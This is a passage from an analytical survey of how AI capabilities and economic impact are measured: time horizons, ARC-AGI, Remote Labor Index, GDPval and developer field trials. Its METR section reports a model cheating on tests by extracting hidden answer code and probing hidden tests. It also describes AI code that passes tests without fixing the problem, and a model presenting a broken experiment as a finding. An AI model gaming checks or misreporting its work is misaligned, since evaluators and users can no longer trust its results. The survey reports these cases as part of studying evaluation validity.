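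Chan and colleagues suggest that companies could shorten the cycles by further training one model instead of starting again, or by using more efficient methods to reach a given level sooner. If training becomes twice as efficient, a company can train an equally good model in half the time or a better one in the same time, but it can't get the full benefit of both.

Ord also doubts that recent data can settle whether an explosion is under way. Whether growth reaches infinity depends on returns at every future level of capability, but researchers can measure returns only at the levels reached so far. Returns above 1 today are some evidence of an explosion, but they could fall later. The equations are also very sensitive to small differences in returns near 1, so an efficiency estimate of 1.07, with a range from 0.45 to 2.52, is weak evidence of whether returns are above or below 1.

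### Whether faster AI research produces general AI

AI research might accelerate without making AI much better at other work. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow abilities that help to improve algorithms from the broad ones that matter to the economy. Only the narrow abilities affect whether the feedback loop in AI research sustains itself. A system could therefore keep getting better at making training efficient while remaining poor at work that is hard to check or for which there is little data.

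Chan and colleagues think data could be more of an obstacle in some fields than in others. Progress in biology, for example, might depend on slower and more expensive experiments than AI research needs, so an explosion in AI research wouldn't necessarily bring equally rapid progress in biology.

Ord points out that many of the models describe growing efficiency but leave out intelligence. Even with unlimited computing power, current methods might still fail on tasks where there is no clear way to score an answer. An AI could also complete tasks of any length on METR's tests and still lack continual learning, sample efficiency or creativity.

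The acceleration could also be brief. If training has two essential parts that use equal amounts of computing power, and AI can improve only one of them, training can become at most twice as efficient, even if that part ends up needing no computing power. Cunningham and colleagues expect uneven abilities to cause "growth spurts" of this kind, which end unless AI learns to improve the other part too.

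The equations don't show whether automated research would produce a successor system with the missing abilities or improve narrow AI so much that those abilities hardly matter.

### Missing measurements

Several of the most important inputs are guesses or come from studies of something else.

| Input | What researchers have | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in software efficiency | Estimates for language models that mostly range from 3 to 10 times a year | The computing power used to train models since 2024 |
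| Spending on AI that does research | No public figures | Companies' spending on staff, experiments and running AI |
| Substitution between AI and human researchers (σ) | Values based on the wider economy | A direct estimate from research teams |
| Substitution between researchers and experiments | Estimates from about 0 to 2.6 | Trials that vary staff and computing power separately |
| Effect of better AI on research | Mainly surveys of workers who use it | Randomised trials with AI of different abilities |
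| Tasks that will stay hard to automate | No data on which ones or how much they would slow research | Records of where automated projects still need people |

Trials with whole research teams would be expensive. As a cheaper substitute, Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. If doubling the researchers alone would barely help, automating their work would probably not help much either until companies had more chips.

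## Uneven abilities in capability tests

Models of growth and of AI research require a figure for the share of tasks that AI can do. This share is hard to estimate because AI's abilities are jagged. The tasks that are hard for AI differ from those that are hard for people, so a few test scores don't reliably predict the rest. In *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, Toner describes AI models that got about half the answers right on a test of PhD-level questions but struggled to say whether lines in a picture crossed once or twice.

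### The experiment with consultants

The word "jagged" comes from a 2023 experiment at the Boston Consulting Group, in which Dell'Acqua, Ethan Mollick and their co-authors described AI as having a "jagged technological frontier". The researchers randomly assigned 758 consultants to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and a short introduction to writing prompts, according to Business Data Solutions' summary of the study, *Dell’Acqua et al. — Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2026).

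Some of the consultants had to come up with a new product and plan its launch, a task with 18 parts. Those using GPT-4 completed 12.2% more parts, worked 25.1% faster and produced work of 40% higher quality. Others had to solve a business case by combining figures in a spreadsheet with evidence from interviews. Of those without AI, 84.5% got the right answer, compared with 60.0% and 70.6% in the two groups that had GPT-4.

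Both tasks resembled the consultants' ordinary work, so the consultants had little reason to expect that GPT-4 would help them with one and make them do worse on the other. However, because the researchers designed the business case so that GPT-4 would fail at it, the experiment can't be used to estimate how common such tasks are. GPT-4 is also long out of date, and newer models may well solve that case.

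### Ten abilities scored separately

Hendrycks and colleagues measure the whole profile of abilities in their definition of AGI by scoring each of the ten out of 10 points. A total score of 100 would mean AGI.

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
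| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

These scores predate the 2026 models, so they are more useful for showing how the profile changed over two years than for describing current AI.

The total can mislead because it weights every ability equally. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects that a system unable to retain anything new would lose only 10 points. Adding up the scores treats the abilities as perfect substitutes, whereas growth models with weak links treat tasks as complements. Combining GPT-5's ten scores with the growth models' formula, with σ at 0.5, gives a total of zero, because no other score can make up for the zero in memory storage. If memory storage scored 1 point, the total would be 37. Neither method suits every job, because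 a receptionist needs lasting memory but someone translating a leaflet doesn't.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that the test also covers many subjects without checking whether a system can cope with unfamiliar conditions. A system could therefore score well on it and still lack human-like generality.

### Learning the rules of unfamiliar games

The ARC-AGI tests are closer to measuring human-like generality. In the first two versions, the test-taker sees a few examples of coloured grids changing according to a hidden rule, then has to apply the rule to a new grid. The third consists of small turn-based games without instructions, so players have to explore, discover the goal and plan how to reach it. ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the tests, says people can solve all the games.

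When ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, AI models could barely play its games. ddxgz reported in *ARC-AGI-3 shows there is still a huge gap* that GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%. Within months, ARC Prize was listing near-perfect scores, although some models that did well on the earlier grid puzzles still failed at the games.

| Model | Date (2026) | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
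|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 9 July | 97.5% | 92.5% | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 24 July | 97.5% | 90.4% | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 | 2 September | 98.5% | 95.0% | 99.95% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 28 September | 96.5% | 83.9% | 72.4% |
| Inkling 2 Small | 5 November | 96.5% | 81.7% | 2.6% |
| GPT-6.2 | 17 November | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100% |

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* also compares how many actions people and AI needed. About 500 members of the public had played the games, and for each level, ARC Prize took the median number of actions among those who completed it. GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to continue to need fewer actions than AI. This result counts against the view that language models can become competent only after far more experience than a person needs.

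The result is limited, though, because it counts the actions a model takes in a game but not the data and practice that went into training the model. The games are also predictable and have fixed goals. Earlier in the year, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* said that the games make "the same demands real-world tasks make of agents". But ARC Prize now stresses that they lack the complexity and open-endedness of the real world, and it does not regard Astra as AGI.

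### Tests of lasting memory

Astra's score depended heavily on what information it could retain during a game. Its best score was 62.7% when it could carry forward only its own notes, and 99.9% when the test setup also preserved its hidden reasoning and condensed long conversations.

This provides some evidence for both sides of the dispute over Byrnes's textbook example. When Astra had only its notes, it lost much of what it had worked out, as Byrnes would expect. But it could learn an unfamiliar game from its context, without further training. It also invented a compact algebraic shorthand for objects, rules and plans, similar to the explanations that one of Byrnes's respondents thought a model could write for itself.

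Hendrycks and colleagues' memory tests come closer to measuring continual learning than ARC-AGI-3, which doesn't test whether a system retains what it learns in one game. One memory test checks whether a system keeps applying a user's preferences and corrections over time without a reminder. In others, the system has to recall a story, or carry out a sequence of steps it learned earlier when given only the procedure's name. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero for memory storage.

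A higher score on such tests would still be hard to interpret. Reynolds notes that models can imitate lasting memory by using very long contexts or looking up stored records. An assistant that consults a file of customers' preferences might pass the test about corrections without getting any better at dealing with customers. A stronger test would have the system do a job for a month while keeping notes. It would then compare the system with a fresh copy that has the same notes, using new cases that the notes don't cover. If the original did no better than the copy, the month would have taught it nothing beyond what it had written down.

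### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's time horizons are the best-known attempt to express AI's abilities in units that people can understand. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then has an AI agent attempt each task six times and fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the human time. The curve can be written as

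p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b),

where p is the chance of success, t is how long the task takes a person, h is the time horizon and b is how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is 50%. If h is 8 hours and b is 1, the agent has an 80% chance of completing a 2-hour task but only a 20% chance with a 32-hour one.

A horizon of 8 hours refers to how long a task would take a person, not how long the agent works alone. The agent usually finishes much faster. The human time is that of someone new to the project, such as a freelancer, so an experienced employee might do the same task more quickly.

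The published estimates rose quickly, but their margins of error grew as well.

| Model | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2 hours 17 minutes | |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 hours 49 minutes | 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, counting cheating as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, leaving out cheating attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
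| GPT-5.6 Sol, counting cheating as success | over 270 hours | |

The figures for Opus 4.6 come from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra 2026). In January, Cotra predicted a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, but by March she thought this was much too low.

In November 2026, METR published an update based on longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task that models can complete now doubles about every 3.6 months. METR's earlier set of tasks gave a doubling time of about 197 days since 2019 and about 131 days since 2023.

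### Why the measure is reaching its limits

METR considers estimates above 16 hours from its earlier set of tasks unreliable, because too few of those tasks are that long. Longer tasks are also harder to time, and for many of them METR has only an expert's guess at how long a person would take.

Cheating also makes abilities harder to measure. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest rate of detected cheating of any public model that METR had tested with its standard setup. In one task it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer, and in another it used trial submissions to find out what the hidden tests contained. METR concluded that none of its three figures for the model was a robust measure of ability.

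The trend in time horizons is more reliable than the individual estimates. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that allowing for uncertainty about how long the tasks take humans changed the doubling time by less than 10%. But systematic errors in those times could make each horizon too high or too low by a factor of 2.3.

Doublings of the time horizon don't necessarily represent equal progress, either. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AIs and found that tasks of between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Raising the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

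Horizons also vary widely between kinds of work. According to METR's note on the measure's limitations (2026), horizons for mathematics are similar to those for software, but horizons for using a computer by looking at the screen are 40 to 100 times shorter. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world was about two minutes. A single horizon therefore describes only one part of AI's uneven abilities, and software is a part where AI is strong.

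### Reliability over many steps

A 50% success rate is enough for some work, such as searching for a proof that a computer can check, but far too low for paying invoices. The METR researcher thinks some tasks aren't worth automating unless AI succeeds at least 98% of the time.

This is a demanding standard for long tasks. If an agent gets each step right 95% of the time and can't correct its mistakes, it completes 20 steps without error 36% of the time (0.95²⁰). If it notices and repairs half its mistakes, the figure rises to 60%. To reach 98% without repairing mistakes, it would have to get each step right about 99.9% of the time.

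Real failures are less evenly spread than this calculation assumes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. An employer could have people do the tasks that GPT-5 always fails. The tasks with mixed results are more of a problem, because someone has to check the result every time.

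A longer horizon also doesn't reduce human work in proportion. If an agent needs help half as often but gets stuck on harder problems, helping it may take twice as long each time. Measuring the time saved would require records of how long people spend writing instructions, waiting, checking and making corrections, which even a very accurate horizon estimate wouldn't provide.

### Merging many tests into one score

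An index that combines many tests, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, is useful for tracking overall progress, especially when no single test suits both old and new models. But two models can have the same score and quite different abilities.

On the first two ARC-AGI tests, Claude Sonnet 5.5 averages about 90% and Inkling 2 Small about 89%, so the two models look almost equally good at learning new rules. On the third test, Sonnet scores 72.4% and Inkling 2.6%. Differences in the test setup may explain some of this gap, but nobody could have predicted it from the averages.

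A merged score also depends on which tests go into it. Epoch AI found that AI progress had accelerated on three measures, but all three rely mainly on programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers. It found no acceleration on a fourth, WeirdML V2, but had too little earlier data to be confident.

It's also hard to know how large a given gain in the index is. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that no measure of AI capability has equal-sized units the way a thermometer does. A small rise in a benchmark score can reflect a much bigger advance in ability than a large rise does.

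Forecasters sometimes convert the index into time horizons, which can compound the problem. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) found that horizons estimated this way at 80% success were 33 times as long as those OpenAI measured on its own work, and 41 times as long as those Google measured on its own. Some of this difference may come from the conversion rather than from METR's tests, but the difference is a strong reason not to read such forecasts as predictions about ordinary work.

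### Whether the gaps will close

Toner gives several reasons why AI may stay very uneven even as it improves. The first is that some kinds of work are hard to check. Developers can use reinforcement learning to make models much better at programming because a computer can test the result, but a business strategy may take years to prove right or wrong.

Another reason is that some work depends on context that is hard to give a model. A programmer can give a model an entire codebase as text. One of Toner's colleagues manages grants at Georgetown University, which involves awkward websites, outdated guidance and knowing whom to phone for an exception. Very little of this could be pasted into a model. Toner also expects slower progress in work where opponents try to trick the AI, and in work that depends on physical experience, such as repairing improvised laboratory equipment. Mollick argues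 that a single gap in an AI's abilities can hold up a whole process, like a weak link in the growth models.

Others expect the gaps to be temporary. Toner, who doesn't share this view, describes two versions of it. In one, AI becomes a "drop-in remote worker" that can take over a job without the employer changing anything. In the other, AI automates its own research and then uses it to fix whatever it still does badly. The second could happen even if AI is very uneven at first, so today's gaps are only weak evidence against it.

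The trend data partly support each side. Between GPT-4 and GPT-5, seven of the ten scores in Hendrycks and colleagues' test rose, including three that had been zero. But scores for memory storage, memory retrieval and speed didn't improve, and the standard deviation across abilities rose slightly, from 2.7 to 3.1 points. The gap on ARC-AGI-3 closed much more completely, within a few months.

A weakness can also shrink in absolute terms while the relative gap stays the same. METR found similar exponential growth in several domains, despite the large differences in horizon. If horizons double every 131 days in both software and visual computer use, a horizon 40 to 100 times shorter in visual computer use means a lag of about 1.9 to 2.4 years. Both domains would eventually reach any given horizon, but software would stay just as far ahead. The growth rates may not stay equal, but the example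 shows how both readings can fit the same trend.

Test results probably exaggerate how readily gaps in ability close. The METR researcher says that benchmark developers mostly choose tasks that models can't yet do but may manage within one or two years. A test also needs a reliable way of scoring answers, which model developers can use to train the next model. Tests are therefore less likely to reveal gaps that are far from closing or that nobody knows how to score.

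*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) extended METR's tests to some of that harder, more open-ended work. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results show that a gap in judgement remained in November 2026, but one round of tests can't show how fast it is closing.

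## Tests on complete professional projects

Completing whole projects is stronger evidence that AI can substitute for people than answering questions or doing isolated steps, because a failure at one step can make the rest of the work worthless. For example, if an AI knows a lot about animation or can write a good script, but can't produce the finished video, a client who wants an animated advertisement still has to hire an animator. To replace the animator, the AI has to interpret the brief, use the software, notice its own mistakes and deliver files that open.

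Even a complete project is only part of a job. An animator also finds clients, asks what they want and makes changes when they complain, and tests of complete projects leave most of this out.

### Work that a client would accept

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tested AI agents on 240 projects, most of which freelancers had already done for paying clients. The researchers, mainly from the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, recruited 358 freelancers on the online marketplace Upwork, where they had worked an average of 2,341 hours. The researchers bought 550 samples of the freelancers' past work, for an average of $41 each. They discarded samples that were incomplete or unsuitable and added some projects from elsewhere. Each project consists of a written brief, the files needed to do it and the professional's finished work.

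The average project took a professional 29 hours and cost $633, but half took less than 11.5 hours and half cost less than $200. The projects cover 23 of Upwork's 64 categories, including architecture, product design, video, audio and data analysis. The researchers left out physical work, teamwork, projects that involve talking to the client and work whose results take time to appear. They also left out back-end programming, because judges couldn't easily inspect it in a web browser. The index therefore omits some work that AI does well and some that it probably does badly.

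Three people compare each AI deliverable with the professional's, and the majority decides. An AI succeeds if its work satisfies the brief at least as well as the professional's and a reasonable client would accept it. Mazeika and colleagues first tried detailed checklists, but found that a design could satisfy every item and still look unprofessional.

The judges agreed 94.4% of the time, but two judges who each rejected 97.5% of deliverables at random would agree about 95% of the time. The agreement rate is therefore weak evidence that the judging was reliable. It will be more informative now that AI succeeds more often.

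When the benchmark launched in October 2025, the best agent, Manus, succeeded on 2.5% of projects, or about six of them. These were worth $1,720 out of a possible $143,991. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* later reported 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* gives 41.3% for the model released in November 2026.

| Agent or model | Share of projects completed |
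|---|---|
| Manus (best at launch) | 2.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 17.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 20.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

With so few projects, chance alone gives the latest score a margin of error of about six points either way, which is small compared with the rise.

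Better testing conditions explain some of the improvement. According to *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026), the first agents had only an hour per project and little relevant software. By the time of Fable 5, agents had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications and a second AI to criticise their drafts. But Claude Opus 4.5 scored only about 4% even with more software and a much longer time limit, so most of the later rise probably came from better models.

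The Center for AI Safety also found that success rates didn't fall on projects that take people longer. Models could finish some digital art in minutes that would take a person hours, but couldn't transcribe music, which a skilled professional does quickly. A time horizon is therefore a poor summary of AI's ability at this kind of work.

### Why GDPval scores are higher

OpenAI's test of professional work produces much higher scores. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) covers 44 mainly digital occupations with high total pay, chosen from the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of American GDP. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote its 1,320 tasks based on their own work. The tasks take an average of seven hours to complete. One is to prepare a price quote for a customer of a medical equipment manufacturer.

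Experts in the same occupation compare the AI's work with a professional's, without being told which is which. On the 220 tasks that OpenAI published, the best model at launch, Claude Opus 4.1, did at least as well as the professional 47.6% of the time. Brand and Burnham reported that GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 74% by February 2026, with 60% wins and 14% ties. Mercor's *The GDPval leaderboard*, a separate ranking on the published tasks, lists a top score of 79.9%.

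GDPval's results differ from the Remote Labor Index's partly because the work is different. GDPval tasks are mostly research and writing, and they usually produce documents or spreadsheets. AI is better at producing these than 3D models or long videos.

GDPval also supplies the full context in the instructions, while office workers often have to find out what a task is before starting it. Patwardhan and colleagues found that models did worse when given less context. GDPval also excludes tasks that require a lot of unwritten knowledge, private data, a company's own software or communication with other people.

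GDPval graders choose the better of two pieces of work, while Remote Labor Index judges also decide whether a client would accept the AI's version. GDPval's human graders agreed with each other only 71% of the time. Random disagreement pushes scores towards the middle, which overstates the performance of a model that is usually worse than the professional and understates that of one that is usually better.

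Task length probably matters less. Brand and Burnham also reviewed APEX-Agents, a test of banking, consulting and corporate law tasks that take people about two hours. The top score was only 30% in February 2026, although the tasks were shorter than GDPval's. Agents have to find the relevant files among duplicates and files from unrelated projects, as they might in a real office. But the test's creators also revised the tasks to make them harder for AI, so the extra files may not explain the low score.

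### Work inside one organisation

Epoch AI has tested models on work that its own staff regularly do, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. The models have to gather context and use tools, and people grade the results against the standard Epoch expects of employees. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that in November 2026, none of six models fully met that standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although their scores on Epoch's merged index of capabilities are nearly the same.

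Two Claude models reached a contractor's level when analysing a data centre, which is below Epoch's standard for employees but still a level that people are paid to meet. In research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the most important findings. They also rated their own work above better work by people.

An average of 82% doesn't mean that AI has automated 82% of the work. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) warn in *We tried to automate Epoch* that models may meet the easier requirements first. In an earlier round they reported, the leading models averaged 65%, but Epoch would have rejected or revised every one of the results if an employee had submitted it.

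However, the lack of completed tasks understates how useful AI is to Epoch. Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step. If researchers drop each task from a test once AI can do it, the number of completed tasks stays at zero however much work AI takes over.

### Code that passes automated tests

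Programming has long had cheaper benchmarks. In SWE-bench Verified, agents try to solve reported problems in open-source software, and a computer checks whether the changed program passes a set of tests. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) found that the software's maintainers would reject about half of the changes that pass.

Four maintainers of three projects reviewed 296 AI-written changes, according to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*. daily.dev's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main*, a summary of METR's study, reports that the maintainers' acceptance rate averaged 24 percentage points below the automated score. METR used human-written changes to adjust for how often maintainers reject good work. Some of the AI's changes were poorly written or broke other parts of the program.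 The Decoder notes that others passed the tests without fixing the underlying problem.

The agents dated from mid-2024 to late 2025, so the rejection rate may be lower now. They also had no chance to respond to the maintainers' comments, as a human programmer would. METR therefore doesn't treat the result as a fundamental limit on what AI can do. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* points out that automated tests can also err in the other direction, rejecting a valid solution because they were written to check one particular change.

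### Tasks, context, grading and cost compared

| | Remote Labor Index | GDPval | Epoch's own work | METR's code review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Mostly past freelance projects, largely visual or audio | Tasks written by professionals in 44 occupations | Regular work at one research group | Reported problems in three open-source projects |
| Context | Brief and necessary files | Full instructions and any reference files | Models must gather some of it | Problem description and existing code |
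| Grading | Would a client accept it, and is it as good as the professional's? | Which piece of work is better? | Does it meet every requirement for an employee? | Would a maintainer accept it? |
| Result | 41.3% of projects | 74% to 79.9% wins or ties | 82% of requirements, no task complete | About half of passing changes rejected |

None of these tests is a representative sample of work. *Toward agent benchmarks that reflect human work* reports that GDPval covers 47.8% of all work activities, more than any other test in the comparison. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, think broad coverage is the wrong aim. Their test focuses on fields where they expect the best models to matter most, including chip design, biology and AI that improves itself. This focus makes sense if automating a few key tasks could transform the economy, because average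 performance across GDPval's 44 occupations might reveal little about those tasks. But a test limited to these fields couldn't show whether poor performance on other work would limit AI's effect on the economy.

Human grading takes a lot of time. Three judges need a combined total of roughly 137 hours to assess one model on the Remote Labor Index, at about 11 minutes per judgement. GDPval's published results used nine comparisons for each of 220 tasks, and each comparison took more than an hour to grade. If graders made each comparison separately, grading one model took about 2,000 hours of expert time.

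Replacing the judges with AI has not worked well so far. The Center for AI Safety adjusted an AI judge until it matched human decisions about older models, then used it on newer ones. The AI judge accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people accepted 6.3%. It ranked the models fairly accurately, but it couldn't reliably judge whether a particular project was finished.

### What a 40% success rate is worth

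An employer has to pay for the AI's failed attempts as well as its successful ones. Suppose an employer needs 100 projects that freelancers would do for $600 each. Each AI attempt costs $100, checking each result costs $60 in labor, and the AI succeeds on 40 projects.

| What happens to the 60 failures | Total cost of 100 projects |
|---|---|
| Freelancers do all 100 projects, without AI | $60,000 |
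| The checker finds every failure, and freelancers start those projects again | $52,000 |
| The checker finds every failure, and freelancers repair them at half price | $34,000 |
| The checker misses six failures that cost $2,000 each, and freelancers redo the other 54 | $60,400 |

If freelancers have to start again after each failure, the employer saves 13%. Missing just six of the failures wipes out the saving.

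Under the same assumptions, the AI has to succeed about 27% of the time before it saves any money, so an AI with a 15.8% success rate would raise the employer's costs. The threshold rises to 80% if a freelancer charges only $200, which is about the median price in the Remote Labor Index. Even if the AI cost nothing to run, it would have to succeed on 30% of these $200 projects to cover the cost of checking its work.

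These costs are plausible. The Center for AI Safety capped spending on the Remote Labor Index at $150 per project for Fable 5 and $50 per project for the other two models it tested at that time.

Knowing in advance which projects the AI can do would help. If the employer gave it only the 40 it would complete and sent the rest straight to freelancers, the total would be $42,400.

Patwardhan and colleagues studied a similar arrangement for GDPval, in which an expert tries the model, reviews its work and does the task alone if no attempt is good enough. They found that this could save time and money. But in the example where AI succeeds 40% of the time and freelancers redo every failure, checking and redoing the work still costs 70% as much in human labor as doing everything without AI. AI may therefore be well worth using even if it leaves most of the work to people.

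### Missing generality or missing training

Many of the early failures seem to come from a lack of training or suitable tools. Mazeika and colleagues found that 35.7% of AI deliverables were incomplete and 17.6% had corrupted files. One video lasted eight seconds instead of eight minutes. Developers can easily check for such mistakes and train models to avoid them.

Some faults can be fixed without more training. More than half of the PDFs that GPT-5 produced for GDPval contained stray black squares. Patwardhan and colleagues eliminated these with general instructions to inspect the finished files and check for errors. The instructions also raised GPT-5's win rate by five percentage points, but the rate of serious formatting errors in slides fell only from 86% to 64%.

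Code that passes its tests without solving the problem may also result from training, if developers reward models for passing tests. Poor code quality is harder to diagnose. Regular contributors learn what a project's maintainers prefer from their comments over time, but METR's agents received none. With feedback, they might have corrected their code after one round, or they might have needed the same corrections on every new problem.

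Epoch's tests provide better evidence of missing generality. Fable 5.1 received many examples of Epoch's graphic style but still produced a cluttered chart, which suggests that it couldn't learn the style from examples as a designer could. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too little room to answer, so 22% of the runs returned nothing, and it presented this as an important finding. A good researcher would have suspected the set-up. It's hard to train a model to avoid every mistake of this kind because experiments go wrong in different ways.

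*Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (Mollick, 2026) finds that the newest model's remaining gaps are harder to describe than the simple errors and invented facts of earlier models. We would expect this if training removes the easily specified faults first. The finding doesn't show that better training can't remove the others.

Mazeika and colleagues argue that an AI able to do all current remote work, without overfitting to the test, would probably be general enough to take on new jobs as they arose. A score of 41.3% does not rule this out. The researchers keep 230 of the projects private, so developers can't train on those exact projects, but they can train on similar ones. A more informative experiment would be to train a model on some categories, such as jewellery design and floor plans, and test it on others, such as music transcription. If it improved only in the categories it had practised,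 developers would have to keep paying for new training as work changed.

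## Experiments in real workplaces

Tests on finished projects leave out most of the customers, colleagues and managers around the work. Field experiments include these people. Researchers give AI to some workers or clients and not to others, then compare the results. In most of these experiments AI assists people, so the results can show that it makes them faster, but not that it could do the work in their place. Only a few experiments put AI in a person's position, and those give direct evidence of whether it can substitute for people.

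### Help for customer-support workers

The economists Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied a company that introduced an AI assistant for its customer-support agents in stages, which let them compare agents who had the assistant with agents still waiting for it. *Empowering Business Transformation* (2023), a literature review, reports a sample of 5,179 agents. Agents with the assistant resolved about 14% more issues per hour, according to *An Automated Survey of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023). *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026) reports that novices gained 34%, while the most experienced agents gained little. A staged rollout is weaker evidence than random assignment, because the teams that went first may have been improving anyway.

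According to *Generative AI at work*, a set of reading notes on the study, the assistant ran on GPT-3 and was trained with extra weight on the best agents' conversations. It probably helped novices most because it passed on what good agents had already learned. *Generative AI at work* objects to calling this augmentation, since an assistant that supplies expertise is replacing expertise. That is a fair point about the value of experience, but the study doesn't show how well the assistant would have done without a human agent.

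Averages can also hide losses. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) describes how the Chinese e-commerce company Alibaba tested an assistant with 5,940 of its newer agents in early 2024. One fifth of the agents replied about 12% faster when they used it. Another fifth replied about 9% more slowly, and their customers were 3.5 percentage points more likely to come back within ten minutes.

### Programmers who thought they were faster

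Early trials with programmers found large gains. The biggest covered 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and a third company. *One Developer Is All You Need* (2026) puts the average gain in that trial at 26%, mostly among junior developers.

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), a METR trial, found the opposite for experienced developers. The 16 participants had worked on their projects for an average of five years. They listed 246 real tasks, averaging two hours each, and the researchers randomly allowed or prohibited AI on each one. When AI was allowed, most developers used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

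Tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use AI. They had expected AI to cut the time by 24%, and afterwards they still thought it had cut the time by 20%. Experts in economics and machine learning had predicted a cut of nearly 40%.

Becker and colleagues had developers define each task before they knew whether they could use AI for it. This avoided a weakness of earlier field experiments, which often counted lines of code or finished changes. AI can raise those counts without any more work getting done, for instance if developers split one change into three.

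The sample was small, though, and the 95% interval for the increase in time runs from 2% to 39%. The projects were also unusually demanding, with an average of 1.1 million lines of code and strict standards for contributions. People who know such a project well have less to gain from an assistant unfamiliar with it. Becker and colleagues say the result doesn't carry over to other settings or to later models. The most lasting finding may be that experienced people misjudged the effect of AI on their own speed by about 39 percentage points.

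### Why METR's second trial was hard to interpret

METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025, with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. They worked on more than 800 tasks, and many now used agents such as Claude Code and Codex.

| Developers | Change in time with AI | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All 16 in the first trial | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| The 10 who returned | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
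| The 47 new recruits | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

METR thinks developers probably were faster with AI by early 2026, but regards these figures as very weak evidence of how much faster. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, so developers gave up less money by refusing. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided submitting work that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

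Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take 10 hours by hand, and AI saves 10% of the time on six of them and 80% on the other four. The true saving is 38%. If the developer keeps three of the four tasks where AI helps most out of the trial, the trial measures a saving of only 20%. This problem gets worse as AI improves, because fewer people will agree to work without it.

METR therefore considers its estimates a likely lower bound. It also had trouble measuring the time spent on a task when people worked on something else while an agent ran. It is considering running shorter, better-paid experiments, giving everyone the same fixed tasks, and assigning each developer, rather than each task, to work with or without AI.

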